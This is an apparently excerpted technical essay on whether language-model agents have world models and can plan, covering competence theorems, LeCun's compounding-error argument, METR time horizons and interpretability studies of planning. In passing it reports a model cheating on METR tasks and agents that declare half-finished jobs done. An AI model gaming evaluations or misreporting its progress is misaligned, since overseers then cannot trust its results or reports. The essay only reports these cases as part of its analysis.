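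Cifuentes proves that the theorem survives partial observation, provided that the goals still refer to the hidden states. He acknowledges an odd feature of the proof, which appears if the robot in the hall with the sticky kitchen door loses all its sensors. Its first turn is still a bet on how many of ten pushes will succeed, and afterwards it can move at random until it has made all ten. Only the first turn therefore depends on what the robot knows, and the robot can achieve the goal without finding out that it has.

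This works only because the robot has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slow success counted for less than fast success. That is a serious limitation for language-model agents, which have only so many steps, tokens and so much money to use.

The result also fails if the goals refer to observations. In the extreme case, where every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal at every goal about what it sees while knowing nothing about how the hidden states change. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities one could recover in less extreme cases.

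This distinction matters for software agents. "Make the tests pass" is a goal about what the terminal prints, while "remove the bug" is a goal about the program. Because developers can score the first automatically, much of the evidence for agents' competence involves goals of that kind. An agent that is excellent at making tests pass must know something about what the terminal will print, but this version of the theorem doesn't guarantee that it knows what the program will do.

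### Random choices

The original theorem also requires a deterministic policy, but language models usually sample their tokens. A developer can make the model deterministic by always choosing the most probable token, but the theorem then requires the model to be competent when run this way.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to random policies whose failure rate δ is below one half. The limit is one half because each question offers two options. An agent that tosses a coin between them gets at least half of the best possible chance of success, so it achieves a failure rate of one half without knowing anything. Below that limit, the agent must favour the better option whenever the two options' chances of success are far enough apart. The observer therefore looks for where the agent's more frequent choice changes.

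The bound is looser for a policy that randomises. With fifty attempts, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the largest possible error is 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a policy that never randomises. If δ rises to 0.49, the largest error is 0.27.

The observer also has to measure how often the agent makes each choice. Arghal and colleagues had to run the model repeatedly and count its choices, because the variation is in the reasoning it writes before choosing. They found that once the model has written its reasoning, the probability that the network gives to one action approaches 1, so reading that probability from a single run doesn't show how often the model would choose the action.

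### No single failure rate

The competence condition is the hardest to meet. It requires a single failure rate to hold for every goal up to the given depth, but language-model agents perform very unevenly across goals.

*SkillHorizon* (2026) builds long tasks by combining skills. The model it labels DeepSeek completed 94% of tasks in one family and 6% in another. The theorem measures failure relative to the best possible agent, so a low success rate implies a high failure rate δ only if another agent could do much better. The model labelled Grok completed 54% of the tasks in the second family. Ignoring sampling error, DeepSeek's chance of success on at least one of those tasks was therefore at most a ninth of the best possible, which makes its δ at least 0.89. The original theorem still applies to a deterministic agent with a δ this high, but Cifuentes's extension to random policies does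 not.

The theorem's standard applies to the whole sequence, so competence at the parts of a task is not enough either. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, finds that agents often make most of their tool calls correctly and still fail the whole task. In *SkillHorizon*, the model labelled GPT met 46% of the local goals in one family of logistics tasks but completed only 4% of the tasks.

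Inefficiency, on the other hand, doesn't count against an agent, because the theorem sets no deadline. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tested a language model on puzzles about stacks of blocks. When each tower contained two interleaved goal blocks, the model's success rate stayed at about 58%, but it found an optimal plan in only 10% of cases. Under the theorem, the longer solutions still count as successes, and only the remaining 42% or so of cases count as failures.

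Better models will improve on these figures, but Lu and colleagues argue that a uniform standard cannot be met, even in principle. Their Proposition 3.1 concerns deterministic policies that use only the current state and the goal. It states that if such a policy is not optimal, then for any δ below 1, it falls short by more than δ on some goal at some depth.

The proof takes a goal at which the agent does slightly worse than it could and requires the agent to achieve it many times in a row. If the agent's chance of success each time is 98% of the best possible, its chance of succeeding six times in a row is less than 90% of the best possible, and its chance of succeeding 35 times in a row is less than half of the best possible.

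The proof assumes that the agent behaves the same way when the goal is repeated as when it appears once, but the definition of the policy doesn't require this. The conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason, if the agent sees only the present state and the goal and never randomises. Suppose the goal is to push the door from the hall and later to turn left from the hall. The agent does the same thing every time it is in the hall, so it can't do both, and its failure rate is already 1 at depth 2.

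Such an agent has no memory of which sub-goals it has completed. A language model reads its own history, so Proposition 3.1 doesn't literally apply to it. Small shortfalls could still multiply over a long task, but whether they do is an empirical question.

### Why next-token training does not make a model myopic

The theorem about myopic agents, which pursue only goals about the next state, might seem to cover language models because they are first trained to predict the next token.

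This confuses how a model is trained with which goals it can achieve. Richens and colleagues classify agents by the goals they achieve and make no assumption about how they were trained. Training on the next token can also reward behaviour that serves distant goals. A recipe begins by telling the cook to heat the oven because the cake will go into it half an hour later. A model that learns to write that first line has learned the first step of a long plan, though its training scored one token at a time. Reinforcement learning may then reward the model for the outcome of a whole task.

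In a subtler version of the argument, a single achievable two-step goal that a language model has no chance of reaching gives it a failure rate of 1 at every depth above 1, which is also how Richens and colleagues describe myopic agents. But the theorem about myopia considers only an agent's choices on next-state goals. If the agent also makes good choices on longer goals, as in the original experiment, those choices provide information that the theorem leaves out.

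### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues respond to uneven competence by dropping the requirement that an agent be competent everywhere. If an agent does well on a small set of goals that depend on a single transition, they bound the error for that transition alone.

Their questions differ slightly from the original ones. The robot must choose between getting through the door exactly r times in ten and exactly r+1 times. With P = 0.3, three successes are the most likely result, at 27%, compared with 23% for two and 20% for four. A perfect robot therefore prefers three to either two or four. These choices imply that P is between 3/11 and 4/11, or about 0.27 and 0.36.

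For n attempts and a failure rate below one half, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n+1)(1−2δ)) + δP(1−P) / (1−2δ)

With 20 attempts, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, this bound is 0.06, compared with 0.12 in the original theorem. Lu and colleagues' comparison makes the gap look larger because it uses the same n in both formulas, though n counts attempts in their proof and sub-goals in the original theorem. Twenty sub-goals allow only nine full attempts, which raises the original bound to 0.17.

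The table gives the largest possible error under each result for δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5.

| Attempts | Original theorem | Cifuentes, random policies | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.118 | 0.219 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.079 | 0.037 |
| 500 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The local bound loses its advantage as the number of attempts grows, because its second term depends on δ and doesn't shrink. Beyond about 240 attempts, the original bound is tighter.

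A more important limitation is that the certification algorithm needs the true probability as an input, which it uses to check whether the agent's choices are consistent with that probability. Lu and colleagues suggest getting the probability from a simulator or from logged data. Their method can then confirm that an agent has learned a probability the tester already has, but it can't discover the dynamics of an environment that nobody has measured.

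We can't conclude anything about transitions that fail the check. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. So the agent's behaviour doesn't show which dynamics it has learned.

The researchers tested the certificate in a maze of 625 cells. The agent usually took a near-optimal route to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but it wandered and often got stuck in loops when the targets were a pen and paper at uncertified ones. As in the original experiment, the agent planned with an explicit model that the researchers had given it, so the test shows that the certificate can locate the reliable parts of a known model, but it isn't evidence about language models.

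### What follows for language models today

Nobody seems to have published a run of the original extraction procedure on a language model. It should be feasible, and Cifuentes has simplified the questions. A policy that never randomises only needs to choose between two sequences of outcomes, such as getting through the door on the first push or failing on each of the first s pushes. If each push succeeds with probability P = 0.3, a perfect agent bets on three straight failures (a chance of 0.34) over one success, but prefers one success to four straight failures (0.24). Those two choices show that P is between 0.28 and 0.32.

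In such a test, the model should have to learn how often the door opens, either by trying it or from its training. If the prompt stated the odds, the questions would test only arithmetic. Even then, wrong answers would be hard to interpret, because a model might estimate the odds accurately and still miscalculate the chance of four failures in a row.

The theorem is useful for language models because it can be applied to one transition at a time. If a model's choices on a small set of goals for a transition are good enough, its policy encodes that transition's probability to within the bound, whatever mistakes it makes elsewhere. This doesn't depend on Lu and colleagues' certificate, since the original proof and Cifuentes's extension to random policies also use only a small set of goals for each transition.

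Ordinary benchmarks do not isolate transitions in this way, so they support a looser inference. If an agent reliably reaches many different goals that depend on what a command does, it is reasonable to conclude that its policy contains a model of that command's effects. This is evidence for only parts of a world model, in the areas where the agent has demonstrated competence.

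## Do errors compound until long outputs must fail?

The competence theorem guarantees little about an agent that fails at long tasks, and LeCun's best-known argument implies that language models will always fail at them. He presented it at a New York University debate in March 2023 and again in his Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). The Harvard slide shows every possible sequence of tokens as a branching tree, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If the model has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree at each token, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n.

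If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time. The chance halves every 69 tokens, so a 1,000-token answer is correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

The algebra is right, but how long an answer can get before it is likely to fail depends on e, and the slide gives no value for e. If e were 0.007%, or one fatal error in about 14,400 tokens, a 10,000-token answer would be correct half the time. The formula allows a rate that low. It implies only that a long enough answer will almost certainly fail at any fixed rate above zero.

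Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind the formula:

- *Constant rate.* An error is equally likely at every token.
- *Independence.* An error at one token makes an error at another neither more nor less likely.
- *No recovery.* Once the text has gone wrong, it stays wrong.

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman then asked whether the process might correct itself.

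Even if the error rate varies and errors aren't independent, the chance of an answer with no errors is still a product, (1−h₁)(1−h₂)…(1−hₙ), where each h is the hazard, the chance of an error at that token if there has been none so far. This product has to shrink exponentially only if the hazard stays above some minimum greater than zero. For example, if the hazard starts at 1% and falls smoothly, halving every 100 tokens, the chance of an answer with no errors never drops below 23%, however long the answer is.

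### Tokens that matter more than others

Most tokens are easy to get right, which is one reason to doubt that the rate is constant. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate them from a minority of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the subject. If k of the n tokens are key,

P(correct) ≈ (1−e_key)^k × (1−e_non)^(n−k)

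Suppose ordinary tokens never fail, key tokens fail 1% of the time, and the number of key tokens, k, is the square root of the answer's length, n. A 10,000-token answer then has 100 key tokens and is correct 37% of the time, the same chance LeCun's formula gives for a 100-token answer. If k grows only with the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of the length. If k stops growing, because even a book depends on a limited number of decisions, extra length doesn't reduce reliability further.

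All of this requires k to grow more slowly than n, and the evidence for that is thin. The main measurement Arbuzov and colleagues cite is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share is the same at every length, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is still exponential, with a half-life of about 770 tokens instead of 69. The error rate of ordinary tokens must also fall towards zero, since a fixed rate of 0.01% would alone spoil 63% of 10,000-token answers. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they built their model from other people's findings and did not fit it to data. Nobody had measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark, so the model shows only how language models could avoid exponential decay.

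The assumption that errors are independent is easier to doubt. Suppose a model makes no errors on 90% of questions and gets a tenth of the tokens wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is 1% per token, as in LeCun's example, yet at least 90% of its answers are flawless, however long they are. At the same average error rate, clustered errors spoil fewer answers than independent ones.

### What recovery changes

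Whether a model can recover from a mistake depends partly on what counts as leaving the tree of correct answers. If a reasoning trace contains a wrong calculation and then a correction, the text never left the tree, because it could still reach a correct answer after the mistake. On this reading, e is the chance of a mistake that the model never repairs, which could be far lower than the rate at which it makes mistakes.

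Miranda proposes a simple alternative to LeCun's formula, in which a system moves between being on track and off track. Suppose that at each step it has a 1% chance of going off track when it is on track, and a 20% chance of getting back when it is off. After many steps, the probability that it is on track is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. Because the system starts on track, the probability falls towards that figure but never drops below it. Miranda reports no data, but suggests testing which model better fits the success rates of real systems as their outputs get longer.

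Writing more tokens often improves a model's final answer. This counts against the simple version of LeCun's prediction, because if every extra token only added risk, a long trace before the answer would lower accuracy. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. Under that restriction, GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. Models that write out their reasoning can complete tasks that take people many hours, although the comparison is rough because the tests are different.

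Recovery doesn't help when one error is enough to cause failure. In the example with 1% errors and 20% recovery, the system is on track 95% of the time, but its chance of getting through 100 steps without going off track is 37%. Only the final state matters for an essay or a calculation, but every step matters when an agent can delete a database or send money to the wrong account. LeCun's formula applies to the agent's irreversible steps, using its error rate on those steps.

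### A long sum with the plan supplied

The most direct experiment on compounding is in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which tested how many steps a model can carry out when the prompt supplies the plan and all the knowledge needed. Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

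They begin with the same assumptions as LeCun. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting H steps right is p^H. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step can complete a 69-step task about half the time. At the same success rate, it can manage 693 steps if it is 99.9% accurate, and about 6,900 if it is 99.99% accurate. The compounding that LeCun treats as fatal therefore also magnifies small improvements. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

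Real models did worse than a constant error rate would imply. Sinha and colleagues first had Qwen3 and Gemma3 models answer with no written reasoning and one word per turn. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns dropped as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. When every earlier answer in it was correct, models were still somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct record, but they too got worse after a record full of mistakes. This is likely because a network trained to continue text will also continue a pattern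 of errors.

This finding supports LeCun's argument more than his own formula does, because it means that one error can make the next more likely. In work where a model could otherwise repair a mistake, this effect lowers its chance of recovering. It does not shorten the horizons in the experiment, because Sinha and colleagues count a task as failed at the first mistake.

The effect disappeared in models trained to reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the record were all wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task instead of producing a likely continuation, or that each turn may have started afresh because the software removed earlier reasoning from the record. The reasoning traces did not refer to previous answers,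 and deleting the history also helped models that do not reason. Telling models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. Among models that used reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 additions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

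The task is artificial, and real work can go wrong in many more ways. Long projects require success at long sums, but they also require much more.

### How long a task can models finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on more realistic work. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the increase mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

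By mid-2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the test's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks, so its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not endorse any of these figures.

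*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November, using a suite with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 22 times o3's horizon. If failures come at a constant rate, that rate has fallen from about 0.6% per minute of human work for o3 to about 0.03% for the recent models.

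The trend is more certain than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

These results contradict the prediction that language models must fail at long work, at least for any length people now care about. They do not show that the models are reliable, because a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. They also do not show that LeCun's curve has the wrong shape, because the horizon can keep growing while success still falls exponentially with length, provided e keeps shrinking.

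### Does failure become less likely as a task goes on?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents' success rates do fall exponentially as tasks get longer. He found that METR's early data fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. An agent's 50% horizon would then be its half-life, so it would complete 25% of tasks twice that long. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* gives a rationale close to LeCun's, that a task may be a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt.

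Ord has since changed his mind because of a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter κ for how the hazard changes over time. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)^κ. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard, and a κ below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. The fitted κ was below 1 for every model, and Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. For humans on the same tasks, κ was 0.37.

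The difference is large far from the horizon, as the success rates implied by each value show:

| Task length | κ = 1 (constant hazard) | κ = 0.6 (typical model) | κ = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a model with a given horizon, a falling hazard implies a higher success rate on very long tasks than a constant hazard does, but a lower one on short tasks. If a model has a 40-hour horizon, a constant hazard implies that it can do 35-minute tasks with 99% reliability. With κ = 0.6, it can do only two-minute tasks that reliably.

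It is less clear that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute falls as it works. METR's data compare tasks of different lengths and do not follow one attempt minute by minute, and as Hamilton points out, long tasks also tend to be hard. The measured hazard could fall because some tasks suit a model better than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks. If its failure rate were constant and the same on every task, it would then complete 5% of ten-hour tasks. It instead completes 47%, because nearly all its successes come from the tasks that suit it. LeCun's formula could therefore hold exactly for each task without describing the success rate across all of them.

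The data don't settle which curve is best, either. METR's own curve, in which success on very long tasks falls as a power of their length, fits about as well as Hamilton's, yet Ord notes that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) allows difficulty for AI to be any smooth function of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed risk per minute, which would make failure much more likely on a 30-minute task than on a 2-minute one.

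### Where recovery comes from

Models can notice mistakes by rereading their own work, but *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without some external check. A model can also break correct work while reviewing it. In the earlier example, if reviewing produced the 20% chance of recovery but raised the chance of going off track from 1% to 5%, the system would be on track 80% of the time instead of 95%. The survey also describes agents that lose track of earlier decisions, and others that declare a half-finished job done, which leaves them no chance to recover.

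The reasoning models in the running-sum experiment do not contradict this. They avoided the influence of earlier mistakes without going back to correct them.

Some researchers still treat compounding as a serious defect. In *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a procedure that generates text in segments, measures the model's uncertainty over each one, and erases and rewrites the most uncertain. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 38% for the best rival training method. The improvement suggests that models lose accuracy when they can't revise tokens they have already generated. But the method changed only the training and generation procedure, and the model still generates one token at a time.

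Voting is another remedy. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues reported using it to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes at least 1,048,575 moves, without an error. For each move, the system made a fresh call to a language model, supplying the strategy and the current position. It sampled several answers, discarded those with signs of confusion, and accepted a move once it led by a set number of votes.

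A small increase in the number of votes can offset a very large increase in length. Suppose each sample is right 99% of the time, and all the wrong samples agree with each other. If a move needs a three-vote lead to be chosen, the wrong move wins about once in 970,000 steps, and the chance of a perfect million-step run is 34%. With a four-vote lead, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99%.

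But voting works only when samples fail in different ways. If a model lacks a fact, most of its samples may give the same wrong answer. The puzzle was also easy to divide into independent moves, and no call had to process a long history. Both the model and the software around it contributed to the run's success, and Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem how much each contributes to the ability to do long tasks.

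Computer-checked mathematical proofs are a stronger test, because a proof checker rejects a proof if any step is invalid. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

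With a checker, a model can replace a rejected step before building on it, so errors don't compound. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time. With a checker, it needs about 2,000 tries to write 1,000 valid steps. Without one, its chance of writing all 1,000 correctly in a single pass is one in 2^1000. Real proofs are harder than this, since a valid step may not bring the proof closer to its conclusion. But the comparison shows why Miranda thinks the important contrast is between autoregressive models with and without a checker, not between autoregressive models and other designs.

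Few kinds of work have a checker this good. Software tests miss some mistakes, and there is no test for whether a research direction is worth pursuing. METR's November update included tasks with no such test, which asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This may reflect poor judgment more than accumulated error, but it fits the pattern that models do best where an external check exposes their mistakes.

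### The same problem in LeCun's design

LeCun's planner also builds each prediction on the previous one. In the Brown slides, LeCun acknowledges that the detailed levels of his proposed hierarchy are inaccurate or hard to compute over long ranges.

Errors can build up differently there, because the representations are continuous. Suppose each prediction adds an error of size ε, and the dynamics stretch existing errors by 10% at every step. After 50 steps the total error is more than 1,000ε. If the dynamics shrink errors by 10% instead, the total never exceeds 10ε. A language model has some protection from small errors, since a slight disturbance inside the network doesn't affect the text unless it changes the next token, but when the token does change, the error can be large.

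Autoregressive language models and LeCun's architecture can both limit compounding errors by checking results as they go. Compounding is a problem for any system that acts for long without feedback, so it gives no special reason to prefer his architecture.

### What the theorem can add

The theorem can't answer this critique, because it assumes the competence that LeCun's argument denies. Only measurements can settle whether the assumption holds.

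The theorem shows how much compounding would matter if it occurred. Suppose each sub-goal multiplies an agent's chance of success, relative to the best possible, by 0.99, so that its failure rate at depth n is 1 − 0.99^n. Small shortfalls multiply in the same way in Lu and colleagues' Proposition 3.1. Longer goals help at first because they give finer information about the transition probabilities, but beyond a depth of about 100 the growing failure rate outweighs the benefit. At that depth, the theorem guarantees accuracy only to within 0.12 for a transition probability of one half. If the shortfall per sub-goal were a hundred times smaller, at 0.01%, the best depth would be about 10,000 and the guarantee would be ten times tighter, at 0.012.

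## Can a next-token predictor plan by predicting consequences?

An agent can carry out a long task without having worked out for itself what to do. In his slides, much as in his 2022 paper, LeCun distinguishes System 1 agents, which react to the current state, from System 2 agents, which use a world model to search for a good action. He says language-model agents "work (or don't work)" in the first way.

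Suppose an agent has to swap the names of two files, red and blue. It could start by renaming red to blue, or by giving red a temporary name. A System 1 agent outputs whichever command its training has made most likely, whereas a planner first uses its world model to predict what each command would do. Renaming red to blue would overwrite the blue file, and no later command could bring it back. Giving red a temporary name loses nothing, and two more renames complete the swap, so the planner chooses that.

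An agent that has read many tutorials on swapping files will also use a temporary name, without predicting anything. To tell whether an agent is planning or repeating what it read, we have to look at how it chose. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, offer a usable test. A system plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the resulting plans influence what it does. A system doesn't need a separate world-model module to meet this test.

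A language-model agent could plan by predicting consequences within a single forward pass, which is one run of the network to produce the probabilities for the next token. It could also list options and their likely results in a reasoning trace. Or an ordinary program could search over possible actions and call the language model only to predict what each one would do.

### Inside a single forward pass

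The best-known evidence that a language model looks ahead comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They approximated parts of the network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept, and traced how the features influenced one another. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

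Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. A model that was improvising would look for a rhyme only after writing most of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit". When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme itself, it ended with "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

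The planned word affected the rest of the line too. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording in the middle of the line. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their copy of the network missed some features.

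These experiments show a model choosing an ending in advance and writing towards it. Under the three-part test, the model formed a plan and the plan influenced its behaviour, but it is less clear that the model evaluated the plan. "Rabbit" and "habit" may have been a shortlist, but the experiments don't show the model working out which line each would need and comparing the results. The model was also predicting its own words, which it controls, and not how anything outside it would respond.

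Attempts to repeat the finding on open models have had mixed results. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break usually made it the first word of the new line without changing the rhyme. In another test, Jacopin replaced the network's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin regards the result as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation, because the models were much smaller than Haiku and the features were found with a different method.

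In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes that word to appear and shapes the words before it. In one simple case, the model must anticipate "accountant" to know that "an" follows "Someone who handles financial records is". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably. Suppressing its features for the planned word made it less likely to write "an".

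The same models showed little planning in couplets. They wrote most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme, and retrieved the sound that ended the first line only near the end of the second. In the larger models, Hanna and Ameisen could switch the rhyme about 40% of the time by steering the rhyme features, but the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did.

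Larger open models seem to prepare earlier. In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model tested, and steering at the line break also worked in some, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes and found that information about the coming rhyme appears at the line break as models grow. But a probe can read information that the network never uses. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model only listed the even numbers, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, though the task requires no planning.

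All the open models in these studies are far smaller than today's strongest models, so the results do not show the limit of what a model can do in a forward pass.

### What game-playing networks show

Game-playing networks provide stronger evidence that a forward pass can account for consequences. They aren't language models, but they are relevant to LeCun's contrast because they also map a state directly to an action.

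In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program, but they removed the search. The network alone processes a position once and outputs a probability for each move, and its rating on the chess site Lichess is still above 2600. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it treats each of the 64 squares like a token.

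The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker one didn't, to test whether the network's first move depended on the move it would make after the opponent's reply. They replaced the network's activations on the square where that later move would land with activations from a slightly altered position. On average, this lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. Making the same replacement on even the most influential unrelated square changed the log odds less than a third as much. A probe also predicted the later move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

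Look-ahead was especially likely in these puzzles, so the result doesn't show how often the network uses it. Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does, and that it processes positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's move separately. But according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), habits learned in training can override the network's look-ahead. A bad move is therefore weak evidence that the network failed to look ahead.

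Leela's network learns partly by imitating the moves its search program prefers, so it had a planner to copy. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had no planner to copy. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without an explicit world model, and does three rounds of internal computation before each move.

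Using probes on the network's activations, researchers could predict whether the player would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In the researchers' examples, the routes grew from both ends, and the network replaced some that turned out to be blocked. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

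To test whether the plans affected the network's moves, the researchers altered its activations to represent a longer route than the one it would have chosen. Depending on the layer they altered, the player took the longer route 90–99% of the time, and pushed a box along a longer route 56–81% of the time. Alterations based on untrained probes succeeded at most about a third of the time.

The Sokoban network meets all three conditions for planning, although the evidence that it evaluates its plans comes from examples rather than a measurement. The network shows that a system can learn to predict the consequences of its actions even when its designers trained it only to choose actions. LeCun is therefore wrong if he means that a system that maps states to actions cannot plan. The poetry experiments do not settle whether language models have learned anything similar.

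### How next-token training can fail to teach look-ahead

Predicting text may also be a poor way to learn planning. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task that is easy for anyone who looks ahead. Several paths lead out from a central point. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the centre and the end of one path. The model has to write out that path, starting from the centre.

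Suppose one path runs 4, 17, 52, 8 and another runs 4, 31, 6, 90, and the goal is 90. The only hard choice is the first, between 17 and 31. Working backwards from 90 shows that 31 is correct, since 90 connects to 6, 6 to 31, and 31 to 4.

During training, the model receives the correct answer so far whenever it predicts the next number. Given 31, it can follow the one connection leading onwards and write 6 without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintentional cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn more only from the first choice, which gives very little guidance because the model's answers don't improve until it gets every backward step right. If there were ten candidate procedures for each of five steps, it would have to find the one combination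 in 100,000 that works, with no sign of when it was getting close.

The researchers trained several networks, including a version of GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text, on 200,000 examples. The networks fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random. With five paths, they were right about a fifth of the time. This failure differs from compounding errors because the answer goes wrong at the first step.

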